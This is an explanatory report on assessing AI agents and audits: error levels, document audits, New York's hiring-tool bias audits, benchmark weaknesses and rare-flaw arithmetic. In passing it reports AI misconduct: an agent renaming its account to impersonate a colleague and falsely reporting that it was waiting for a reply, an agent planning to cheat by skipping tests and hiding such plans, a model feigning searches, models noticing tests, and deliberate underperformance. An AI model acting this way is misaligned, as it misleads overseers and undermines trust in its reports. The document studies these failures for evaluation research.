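In this example of a **rule-based** error, the airline forbids changes to its cheapest tickets, and the agent's instructions include this rule. A customer with such a ticket asks for a later flight. The agent reads the ticket type, concludes that the change is allowed and makes it. The agent did what it intended, but it failed to apply a known rule that covered the case.

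These two errors look much the same in the airline's database, because each leaves a booking changed when it should not have been. Song and colleagues studied airline tasks of this kind. To tell the two errors apart, they split each change into judging whether the rules allow it and carrying it out.

Agents can also follow the wrong rule. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examines 125 failures that came from "skills", written procedures that an agent loads for certain kinds of task. In two of these failures, the agent loaded a procedure that did not fit the task.

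Wang and colleagues describe a **knowledge-based** error from a real run. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Alex in the directory. It then sent the question to a different colleague, addressed it to Alex, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

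The agent carried on as though Alex had received the question, although the log twice showed evidence that Alex had not. If its instructions contained no procedure for finding a colleague, the error is knowledge-based. But the task gave the agent no authority to rename accounts, so another coder might call the renaming a violation. That label would require evidence in the log that the agent had recognised the limit and ignored it.

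### A rule stated and then overridden

Even a very detailed log may not be enough to determine the level of an error. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), agents played Texas Hold'em poker in a simulator. Before each move, the agent had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, a rule and its decision. The pot odds are the amount the player must pay to stay in, divided by what the pot will then contain. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the current bet).

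Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 made 653 wrong decisions for which all four lines were readable. In 218 of them, about a third, its estimates were plausible and it stated the rule correctly, but its decision did not follow from them. In one hand, it put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule required a raise, but it called because of the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents".

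If the agent intended to apply the rule, the error is a slip, since the intention was right and the execution wrong. The error also fits the definition of a rule-based mistake, because the agent had a suitable rule and misapplied it. If the agent set the rule aside because it judged that the rule didn't suit a weak hand, the error is closer to a violation.

In 99.5 per cent of the 218 cases the agent was more cautious than its rule. Slips in comparing two numbers should go both ways, so this pattern is evidence against them. Wang also told the agent to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the hand. This cut misapplications from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions, so at least some of them came from a habit of hedging that instructions could reduce.

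It is harder to tell whether the agent misapplied the rule or deliberately overrode it. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produced its decision. The prompt spelled out the rule and told the agent to write it down, so its presence in the log shows only that the agent could copy it. Some of these cases may not have been bad decisions, since the rule simplifies poker and a good player might also call with some of these hands.

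A sensible convention is to code such cases as rule-based, mark them as overrides, and report how the results would change if they counted as violations.

The mix of errors also depends on the model. For another model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, only 8.4 per cent of the readable errors were misapplications of the rule, and about half came from poor estimates of its chance of winning. This fits Rasmussen's view that the level depends on the performer rather than the task.

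The poker study also shows that automatic coding can report many slips that never happened. A program that inferred Haiku's decision from its free text found that the action contradicted the decision in 26 per cent of cases. The text often mentioned several options, and the program picked the wrong one. When Haiku had to state its decision on a separate line, the figure fell to 0.7 per cent.

### Other ways to sort agent failures

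Recent taxonomies of agent failure mostly sort errors by where they occur in a run or by what the agent visibly did. For instance, *TRAIL* (2025) divides them into errors of reasoning, of planning and coordination, and of system execution. Some categories in other taxonomies come close to the three levels:

| Taxonomy | Closest to skill-based | Closest to rule-based | Closest to knowledge-based |
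|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | The action contradicts the agent's reasoning | The agent departs from its instructions | The agent uses wrong or incomplete context |
| Song and colleagues | Errors in comparing or ranking results | The agent breaks a rule of the domain | The agent misjudges where it is in the environment |
| Wang and colleagues | The agent drops or misreads an observation | A wrong choice despite adequate information | The agent asserts something it never observed |
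| *Sentry* | Malformed or invalid action | No separate category | Observations don't support the agent's claims or actions |

These matches are rough. A malformed tool call may be a slip, or the agent may have misunderstood the tool. Zhao and colleagues attribute most failures of coding agents to "epistemic" errors, but these may not all be "knowledge-based", despite the similar name. One of their broad groups is the misuse of information, and an agent can misuse information while following a rule.

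The taxonomy also affects which failures coders can describe. Li and colleagues compared their 65 types of failure with MAST, an earlier list of 14 types for systems in which several agents work together. They found that 63 per cent of the failures they had collected from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. The longer list isn't necessarily better, because the two have different purposes and MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

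### Failures outside the levels

Some agents take deliberate shortcuts. According to work cited by Ezell and colleagues, an agent in an evaluation at OpenAI wrote in its reasoning that it would cheat by skipping the tests its code was supposed to pass. *OntoPret* (2025), a scheme for helping machines interpret human behaviour, follows Reason in separating violations from errors. For an agent, the evidence of a violation usually lies in its written reasoning. The work that Ezell and colleagues cite also found that models may learn to hide such plans if developers penalise them for writing the plans down. Coders classifying the failure would then see a skipped test but no reason for it, and might mistake it for a lapse.

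Ordinary software faults have no level either, because the performer made no error. Li and colleagues attribute 568 of the 1,196 GitHub failures they studied, or 47.5 per cent, to causes outside the agent, such as a service that had changed or was down. The share may be quite different in everyday use, because engineers use GitHub to report faults of this kind.

A fault in the scaffold, the software surrounding an agent, can look like the agent's own mistake. Wang and colleagues examined 58 failed runs of a system called Magentic-One. In 26 of them, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

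Researchers who study agents' behaviour often leave out runs that end abnormally or never finish. Zhao and colleagues excluded 1,197 of 5,040 planned runs for this reason, mainly because of infrastructure problems. That is reasonable for their purpose, but an assessor should count these runs as failures without assigning them a level, because a user whose task crashes gets no result.

### Whether the levels transfer

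No published study appears to have repeated Fu and colleagues' comparison on an AI system, though one may exist in a journal that AI researchers seldom read. It is therefore still a hypothesis that trials of AI systems reveal more knowledge-based problems than static audits do.

The hypothesis is plausible for people who work with AI. Fu and colleagues' explanation, that experts find it hard to imagine not understanding a program, should apply to an AI assistant as much as to a website. The explanation doesn't apply to errors by agents. An auditor may well fail to foresee how an agent will misread an unfamiliar situation, but that is because nobody can reliably predict the model's behaviour, however much they know.

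A proper test would give auditors and observers the same tasks, use several evaluators for each method, hide the method from the coders and check for false alarms. It should also examine whether the levels help people choose a remedy. Song and colleagues raised agents' success rates by 6.7 to 12.5 per cent on average without changing the agents, partly by having software check the rules for them. This might be a good remedy for rule-based errors, but they grouped failures by their own categories rather than by level.

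## Reviewing documents and checklists

In a document audit, an auditor compares what a developer or operator has written about an AI system with a list of requirements. The auditor can start before the system is finished because nobody has to run it. But the documents mostly describe how people intend the system to behave.

### Five steps

An audit of the shop assistant that looks up orders and pays refunds would go roughly like this:

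| Step | What the auditor does | What this can expose | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Fixes which system, version and uses to examine, and asks who answers for each part | Parts that nobody is responsible for | Uses that staff or customers have invented since release |
| Evidence | Requests data descriptions, instructions, test reports and incident records | Undeclared data, missing tests and missing controls | Differences between the documents and the running system |
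| Criteria | Chooses the requirements and decides what would meet each one | Tests that don't measure what the shop claims | Flaws that no requirement covers |
| Judgement | Compares the evidence with each criterion | Contradictions between documents | Controls that exist but don't work |
| Report | Sets out the findings, their limits and who must fix what | Unclear responsibility for repairs | Whether anyone will carry out the repairs |

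If a shop and its software supplier each assume that the other checks for double refunds, an auditor who asks who is responsible will find that nobody does it. Auditors can find missing controls in governments the same way. The New York State Comptroller found that New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). An earlier audit by the same office found too little central guidance and oversight of AI in state agencies (Government Technology).

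Auditors should ask for the questions behind a test score. Suppose a shop claims that its assistant handles refunds correctly and cites a score of 98 per cent. If the questions all concern a single order, the score doesn't support the claim for conversations about two orders. The auditor then knows that no one has checked whether the assistant mixes up the two delivery dates, but not whether it does.

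Controls are harder to judge on paper. The shop may require an employee to approve every refund above £100, and the auditor can confirm that the rule exists and that someone has the job. If that employee approves every request within two seconds, the rule does very little, and the auditor won't learn this without approval records or a visit.

### The same tasks with and without recorded runs

The closest direct comparison in AI is about benchmarks, not models. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), a program that uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to look for defects in individual benchmark tasks. It reports flaws in the test, such as a wrong official answer, and these aren't direct evidence about whether any model is safe.

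ABA has two modes. In static mode, it reads a task's instructions, its grading tests and its set-up. In trajectory mode, it also reads recorded runs of agents attempting the task and the test results. An issue counts as major if even an expert developer could not work out what the tests require, and as minor if a competent developer could do so with some effort.

In static mode, ABA examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged at least one major issue in 25.7 per cent of them and only minor issues in another 15.1 per cent. The share with major issues ranged from 13.2 per cent in mathematics to 42.2 per cent in safety and alignment. That last figure is a concern for auditors who accept safety scores as evidence.

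Anyone who compares two files can see many of these flaws. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark for coding agents, the agent has to set up an old version of Windows so that a program can send it keystrokes. The instructions don't specify how the program should do this, but the grading test only accepts a connection at one file path.

On the eight benchmarks that ABA audited in both modes, the share of tasks flagged with major issues was on average 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode than in static mode. The share with only minor issues was 2.4 points lower, and the share with any issues was 6.1 points higher. Wang and colleagues write "%", but these must be percentage points, because 8.5 − 2.4 = 6.1 only works if all three are shares of the same total.

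The difference in numbers is modest, but the two modes often flagged different issues. On average, static mode also rated as major only 53 per cent of the major issues that ABA found when it had the runs, with a range of 29 to 63 per cent across individual benchmarks. An auditor without the runs would therefore have missed or underrated nearly half of the major issues, though Wang and colleagues see the result as support for static audits.

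The issues that appeared only in the runs were contamination of the running environment, silent failures and "drift", where something outside the task has changed since its author wrote it. For example, one Terminal-Bench 2 task relied on an online protein database. Some of the database's entries later changed, and the benchmark's own reference solution stopped working even though the task's files were the same.

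Ambiguous descriptions and leaks from the grading tests appeared mainly in static mode, even though trajectory mode had the same files to read. A long log may draw attention away from those files. Two audits of the same task may also differ by chance, as Law and Hvannberg's two inspectors did, so some of the disagreement is probably unrelated to the runs.

Another possible explanation for the extra findings is that ABA simply flagged any task that an agent failed. Wang and colleagues checked this and found that on most of the benchmarks trajectory mode also flagged a fair number of tasks that agents had passed.

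To find out how far ABA can be trusted, they measured its recall (the share of known issues it found) and precision (the share of its reported issues that were real). In the table, the first figure counts only cases where ABA identified the same problem. The figure in brackets also counts findings that were partly right.

| Check | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 21 issues that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers set out to fix (trajectory mode) | 66.7% (81.0%) | 58.3% (70.8%) |
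| 24 known issues in BixBench, a biology benchmark | 62.5% (79.2%) | 50.0% (71.4%) |
| 12 known issues in ScienceAgentBench | 83.3% (91.7%) | 40.7% (51.9%) |
| Manual review of 56 major issues from static mode | not measured | 73% (91%) |
| Manual review of 30 minor issues from static mode | not measured | 63% (83%) |
| Manual review of 25 major issues from trajectory mode | not measured | 92% (96%) |

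The precision in the first row is a minimum, because ABA found real issues that weren't on the maintainers' list. The result in the last row is much better than in the fourth, but this isn't a fair comparison of the modes, because the 25 issues all came from one benchmark and the 56 from twelve. These checks also don't compare the two modes' recall on the same known issues. Even with the runs, ABA missed four of the maintainers' 21 issues entirely, including leftover installation files that let an agent cheat.

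ABA suggests that documents and runs reveal partly different flaws, and that the flaws not visible in the documents often concern conditions that changed or failed without notice. It is not equivalent to the comparison that Fu and colleagues made for interfaces. ABA sorts issues by whether they lie in the instructions, the environment or the grading, not by level of error, and its runs came from tests instead of real work.

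### New York's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly "bias audit" of certain automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, or how often it scores them above the median. The data may come from real hiring, but the auditor doesn't have to watch recruiters use the tool.

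The main result is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which makes the women's ratio 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Employers don't have to act on the result either, according to city guidance described in National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

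Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, from 44 reports. Of these audits, 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8, which indicates a possible problem. But many audits rested on poor evidence. In 16 per cent of the reports, the auditor used test data instead of records from real hiring. Some of these auditors made up applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the resulting ratios didn't measure the tool.

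Records from real hiring had problems too. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that contains little or no data from its own use of the tool. Employers set different minimum scores for candidates, so a tool that treats groups fairly at one company may not do so at another.

Most audits also lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. If a applicants are known to belong to a group, s of them were selected, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between these bounds:

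s / (a + x) ≤ rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose the tool in the example also assessed 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women, the women's rate could be anything from 40/120 to 60/120. With the men's rate still at 0.5, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. Across the audits that disclosed enough information, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is an extreme case, since the people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they were spread across groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure would be 28 per cent.

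Before any audit takes place, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. Researchers at Cornell University checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Some of the other 373 may not use such tools, and others may have concluded that the law doesn't apply to theirs. Outsiders can't tell these employers from ones that are breaking the law, a situation that gives *Null Compliance* (2024) its title.

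### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law. The law firm DLA Piper summarises the review in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

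The two reviewers reached very different conclusions from the same documents. The Comptroller blamed the department's procedure, because its staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. But some of the "potential" problems may be false alarms.

The Comptroller's staff also called the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of these test calls never reached the department. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the department had received very few complaints and hadn't checked whether the helpline was passing them on. This small trial in use showed that the complaints procedure was failing, whereas on paper the low number of complaints could easily have looked like good news.

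The department agreed to most of the recommendations, and DLA Piper reports that the department will add interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. The law was still in force in November 2026. *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that by then the department had warned companies about harmful uses of algorithms and set up a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. It is too early to tell whether the department's reviews of bias audits have improved.

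### Why read the documents at all

Document review is still useful. A reader can find a flaw, such as the shop's wrong refund period for Norway, before anyone triggers it, and correcting a sentence before release takes almost no effort.

Some flaws wouldn't appear however many times the assistant is run. If the shop trained it on customers' letters without permission, it might still answer every question correctly. If nobody has the authority to switch it off, a trial in which nothing goes wrong won't reveal that. Auditors can find such flaws only by asking people or reading what they have written.

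Document review also covers more for the same effort. Wang and colleagues could run static mode on 168 benchmarks, but they compared it with trajectory mode, which needs recorded runs, on only eight. Inspection was also much quicker than user testing in the Hewlett-Packard study. But these savings depend on already having the documents. Gerchick and colleagues needed a team of six and hundreds of hours to find and extract the New York audits, partly because employers published them in different places and formats. Some employers or auditors had also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

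### When a completed checklist misleads

A ticked box can give readers more confidence than the evidence justifies. One New York audit relied entirely on test data, yet its dashboard marked every result green for "clear". Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" various standards even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool on anything.

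A careful reader could spot those problems where the report disclosed the type of data and the number of missing applicants. Other mistakes can't be detected from the report. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) looked for such mistakes in their own work on perturbation audits, which test whether a benchmark measures what its authors claim. The auditor makes small edits to the questions. Changing the layout or wording should not affect the score, but changing the fact the answer depends on usually should. Developers can submit the results to regulators as evidence that their safety tests are sound.

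Li and colleagues audited five safety benchmarks with two small open models and ran into five kinds of failure:

- Some edits never reached the model. For one type of edit, the questions sent to the model were identical to the originals in every case on two benchmarks. An earlier check had put the share at 0.2 and 1.8 per cent, because it examined a different part of the program.
- The program couldn't read many of the answers. On one benchmark it understood only 44 per cent of one model's replies and counted the rest as wrong.
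- The scoring departed from the benchmark's own method. In one case the correct options always came first, which favours a model that tends to pick early options.
- The calculation of uncertainty treated original and edited questions as unrelated, although they came in pairs. This made the results look less certain than they were.
- The measure didn't suit the benchmark. In BBQ, a test of social bias, a fair model should give the same answer when the social group in the question changes, but the measure rewards a change.

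A little arithmetic shows how the first failure can produce a good result from nothing. The audit's main measure was the following ratio:

CSR = Δ_fact / max(Δ_layout, Δ_wording, 0.01)

Each Δ is the average size of the change in score after one kind of edit, and the 0.01 prevents division by zero. Suppose the score moves by 0.10 when the relevant fact changes, by 0.08 when the layout changes and by 0.05 when the wording changes. The ratio is then 1.25, so the benchmark responds only slightly more to facts than to layout. If the layout and wording edits never reach the model, both changes are zero and the ratio rises to 10, which would make the benchmark look excellent to someone reading the report.

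Li and colleagues introduced a second error while fixing the first. Their new scorer requested only the model's most probable next words. When the words it needed weren't among them, the changes in score after layout and wording edits were exactly zero, which again inflated the ratio. They noticed this only because they inspected the underlying probabilities after the rerun.

The study proposes six checks that an audit should pass before anyone relies on it. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark it examined could have passed all six, because two of the checks were not yet fully in place. The study also covers only one team's program, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

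Auditors can still use it to write better checklists. If they ask whether the developer has validated the benchmark, the developer can simply say yes. They would learn more by asking for ten original questions, the edited versions exactly as the model received them, and the model's raw answers, along with the share of edits that changed nothing and the share of answers the program couldn't read.

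## Testing with fixed benchmarks

A benchmark provides the model's own answers, which documents can't, and a program can put the same questions to any number of models. This works well for problems the benchmark's author already has in mind, but much less well for rare or unforeseen ones. A mistake in the scoring can also make the result worthless.

### What a fixed test does well

The shop whose assistant pays refunds within 30 days can test that rule directly. A tester writes 500 refund requests at 28, 29, 31 and 32 days, in different wordings, and counts how often the assistant misapplies the rule. Real customers might take a year to produce as many borderline cases, and some of the assistant's mistakes would cost the shop money. The same approach works for a known capability, such as reading the date on a photographed receipt.

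Fixed tests are also good at catching regressions, which are things an update has broken. The shop puts the same questions to the old and new versions and compares the answers one by one. Suppose the old version gets 960 of 1,000 right and the new one gets 965. The update may have fixed 25 answers and broken 20. If those 20 all concern gift cards, the shop has found a flaw that the totals don't show.

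A fixed test can also help explain a failure seen elsewhere. An agent that fails at a long practical task may have been unable to reason through a problem along the way. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that separate reasoning tests are still useful for checking this. The article also calls GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, "clearly saturated", meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them. A saturated benchmark can still detect a regression. If a score falls from 95 to 80 per cent, something has gone wrong in the model or in the test.

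### Whether scores predict useful work

A randomised trial provides good evidence that better models are more useful. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to complete realistic tasks with one of 13 language models or without one. Each year of model progress cut the time for a task by about 8 per cent.

Merali measured progress by release date and by the computing power used in training, so the trial gives no direct evidence about benchmark scores. Zhu (2026) provides a rough link in *One Capability or Many?*, which analysed 96 configurations of recent models on twelve benchmarks, all run by one operator with the same software. Models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others (the mean rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings), and release date accounted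 for about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Since newer models score higher and also save people more time, a much higher score probably indicates a more useful model. But this argument is indirect, because any two things that improve over time will appear related.

Other studies compare benchmarks with tests that look more like work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) generated benchmarks for particular occupations and found an average correlation of 0.67 between scores on them and scores on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. *TRUEBench* (2025), which tests models as assistants at work, ranks them much as the academic benchmarks GPQA and MMLU-Pro do, with correlations above 0.9. In the *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), scores on exam questions correlated at 0.86 with people's ratings of answers to 47 other questions. These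 correlations are high, but none of the three studies recorded whether anyone got more work done.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, found no clear benefit from higher-scoring models in actual work. In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. Hua followed 297 of these users on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who never used Fable 5, measuring the share of proposed code changes that were merged into the project within a week. This share was only 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (95 per cent confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). It didn't rise after five ordinary model upgrades either.

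Several features of the study could hide a real improvement. Developers were already merging over 90 per cent of their changes, so that share could rise only a little. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95 per cent of the merges were done by the developer who wrote the change, so a merge mostly shows that the developer was satisfied. After Fable 5 came back, only 27 per cent of its former users' changes named the model. Hua found no significant increase in the number of merged changes per week or in the share merged within an hour, which had more room to rise, but nobody measured how much effort the developers saved.

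Hua suspects that developers mostly give models tasks that the older model can already do. Merali's trial suggests that gains can also disappear when people work with the models. Newer models produced better work on their own, but the people who used them finished faster without handing in better work. A ten-point gap on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a particular team will benefit from switching.

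Many benchmark authors also publish little that would help a buyer judge such a gap. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4 per cent came with evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure, and 16 per cent with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) found that an assessor who knows which models people prefer for a given purpose can bring a benchmark's ranking closer to those preferences by giving some questions more weight than others.

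### Situations nobody wrote a question for

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues review about 110 studies of benchmarks' weaknesses and list "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody foresaw, as one of those weaknesses. They also criticise the habit of testing a model once and by itself, which leaves out how it interacts with people and other systems.

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) checked what is missing from alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people want it to. They chose ten influential benchmarks and added JudgeBench, which tests models that judge other models' answers. Two trained coders from outside the team read the benchmarks' papers and documentation and rated each benchmark on eight aspects of how a person and a model work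 together. They gave 0 if the benchmark didn't measure the aspect, 1 if it did so partially or incidentally, and 2 if it did so explicitly.

All eleven benchmarks scored 0 for verification support, which means helping users check an answer, for instance by citing a source or saying how certain it is. Suppose one shop assistant says only that a refund is due, and another adds the delivery date and the rule it applied. A customer can check the second answer much more easily, but none of these benchmarks would score it higher for that. Scores were hardly better for control over how the model reaches its answer, where only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools under a set of rules, received a 1.

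The team then added five benchmarks, and all sixteen scored 0 for verification support. The coders agreed closely across all 128 ratings (kappa = 0.87). Vishwarupe and colleagues present the extension as an answer to the objection that their sample was too small. It is a weaker answer than it seems, because some of the added benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro, mainly test knowledge and reasoning, so nobody would expect them to measure support for users. The coders also scored borderline cases as 0. The audit therefore shows a gap in sixteen prominent benchmarks, but a test that measures verification support may well exist outside this group.

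A separate experiment by the same team suggests that the gap matters. The team gave three models different standing instructions and had the coders rate 180 conversations on the same scale. Instructions to help the user check the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's average for verification support from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o's average stayed at 0.33 under every set of instructions. A shop that added such instructions would have to test them on its own model.

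Using real people's messages doesn't by itself make a benchmark match real use. WildBench draws on more than a million logged conversations, but it scores single responses against a checklist, so it received a 0 on most of the eight aspects.

Adding more questions doesn't necessarily help either. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. In four of the benchmarks, over 95 per cent of the questions tested knowledge and hardly any tested analysis. Across all 23 tasks, a single factor explained 95 per cent of the variation in scores, so most of the tasks separated strong models from weak ones in much the same way. Safety tests can have this problem too. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that safety scores rise with general ability, so a better score may only show that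 the model is more capable.

### The chance of seeing a rare flaw

Even a benchmark with suitable questions can miss a flaw that rarely shows. If each item has the same chance p of revealing the flaw, and the items are independent, then one item misses it with probability 1 − p and all n items miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the flaw at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n, the formula given earlier.

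Setting this equal to a desired chance C and solving for n gives the number of items needed:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

A real flaw shows how large n has to be. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns. So p = 0.000352, and for a test of 1,000 items:

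1 − 0.999648^1,000 ≈ 1 − 0.70 = 0.30

The test has about a 30 per cent chance of showing the flaw at least once. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, it would need n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999648), or about 8,500 items. If the service handles a million turns a day, the flaw appears about 350 times a day.

The same reasoning tells an assessor what a clean result is worth. If no item failed, the flaw may still exist, and the question is how common it could be. The usual method is to find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

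(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, 3/n is the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate.

| Items in the test | Chance of seeing a flaw with a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 | Upper limit on the rate if nothing fails |
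|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10% | 1,000 per 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 300 per 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 65% | 100 per 100,000 |
| 8,500 | 95% | 35 per 100,000 |

A clean run of 1,000 items is therefore compatible with a flaw more than eight times as common as the one in GPT-5.4.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a model will produce an unwanted answer to each test question, even if it doesn't do so during the test. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of questions grows. By extending this trend, they could forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

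### When the formula breaks

The most serious problem is that test items are often unlike real use. In the formula, p equals the rate in real use only if the items resemble a random sample of what users do. A test without a database can't produce the double refund, and a test without a browser can't show the flaw in GPT-5.4, whether it has ten items or 8,500. Even real messages go out of date. OpenAI warns that older public conversations may produce different failures from current traffic, or the same failures at different rates. Models can also often tell that they are being tested, which may change how they behave.

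An author who suspects a particular flaw can use this difference by writing items that provoke it. If the flaw then shows in one item in 100, a test of 300 items has a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. Fixed tests therefore suit known problems, but the failure rate from such a test doesn't measure how often real users will encounter the flaw.

The items may also not be independent. Authors often build large tests from templates, for example by changing the name and the product in the same refund request. If 1,000 items come from 50 templates, and the model always passes or fails all 20 versions of a template together, the test contains only 50 independent trials. If the model then passes every item, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 per cent on the failure rate. An assessor who treated all 1,000 items as independent might have reported 0.3 per cent.

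Finally, the formula holds only if the scorer recognises every failure. If the scorer misses half of them, the effective p is halved. The chance of catching the flaw in GPT-5.4 with 1,000 items then falls to 16 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance requires about 17,000 items.

### Faulty scoring

A scorer can also mark correct answers as wrong. Stanford's *Researchers work to squash ‘fantastic bugs’ hidden in AI benchmarks* describes a benchmark that listed "$5" as the answer to one question and rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". After one benchmark was corrected, the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third lowest to second place.

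The Stanford team looked for faulty questions among those that an unusually large number of models got wrong. A language model assessed these questions, and then people reviewed them. Of the questions flagged in nine benchmarks, 84 per cent had a flaw. Berriche and colleagues flagged questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer, but an automated checker judged that answer wrong in only 23.8 per cent of the 998 it examined. Part of the difference may be that the Stanford team counted any kind of flaw, not only wrong answers. Both figures are percentages of flagged questions, not of all questions. Auto Benchmark Audit read every task and flagged major issues in about a quarter of them.

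Faulty scoring makes rare flaws even harder to find. Suppose a test of 1,000 items marks 2 per cent of correct answers wrong. A perfect model would appear to fail about 20 times. A flaw with a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would add about 0.35 failures on average, and the assessor could recognise a real failure only by reading all the answers marked wrong.

### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train models on text from the internet, where many benchmarks are published with their answers. If a benchmark ends up in the training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a certain kind of problem and has memorised the answers to 200 of the 1,000 questions in a test. It will get those 200 right and about 480 of the other 800, for a score of 68 per cent. It will rank above a model that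 can solve 65 per cent and has memorised none of the answers.

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so they often can't tell how much of a score is due to contamination. Contamination could also explain part of the link between release date and scores in Zhu's analysis, since older tests have had more time to enter the training data of newer models.

Contamination affects tests of rules as well. If the shop's 500 refund requests enter the training data, the assistant may learn to answer those requests but still make mistakes when they are worded differently. The shop can keep its test requests private or write new ones for each test. But outsiders can't check private requests for errors, and new requests make it harder to compare results with last year's.

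A benchmark score can also be too low. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can make a model underperform on purpose, which could help them if a high score for a dangerous capability would bring restrictions.

### Scores that depend on the test software

Between the question and the score there is a chain of software, or pipeline. It formats the question, limits the length of the reply, finds the answer in the text, marks it and calculates a total. Berriche and colleagues varied these steps on their eight cybersecurity benchmarks and identified 15 ways in which the software could change a score without any change in the model. Some of the effects were enormous:

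| Setting | What happened | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The reply ends at the first line break | Qwen3.6 broke off before it reached an answer | 85.9 points higher after correction |
| The reply may contain only five tokens (short pieces of text) | The service that hosted GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and returned error messages, which the program marked as answers | 0.3% before correction, 81.4% after |
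| The total leaves out unreadable answers | Only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers were readable, and both were right | 100%, or 0.2% if all 1,000 count |
| The program requires an exact match | Primus-Merged often began with the right answer and then added other text | 0.3%, or 80.0% if the beginning is enough |

Neither score for Gemma-4 was a sensible measure of its ability. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with more suitable settings, the model scored 70.9 per cent.

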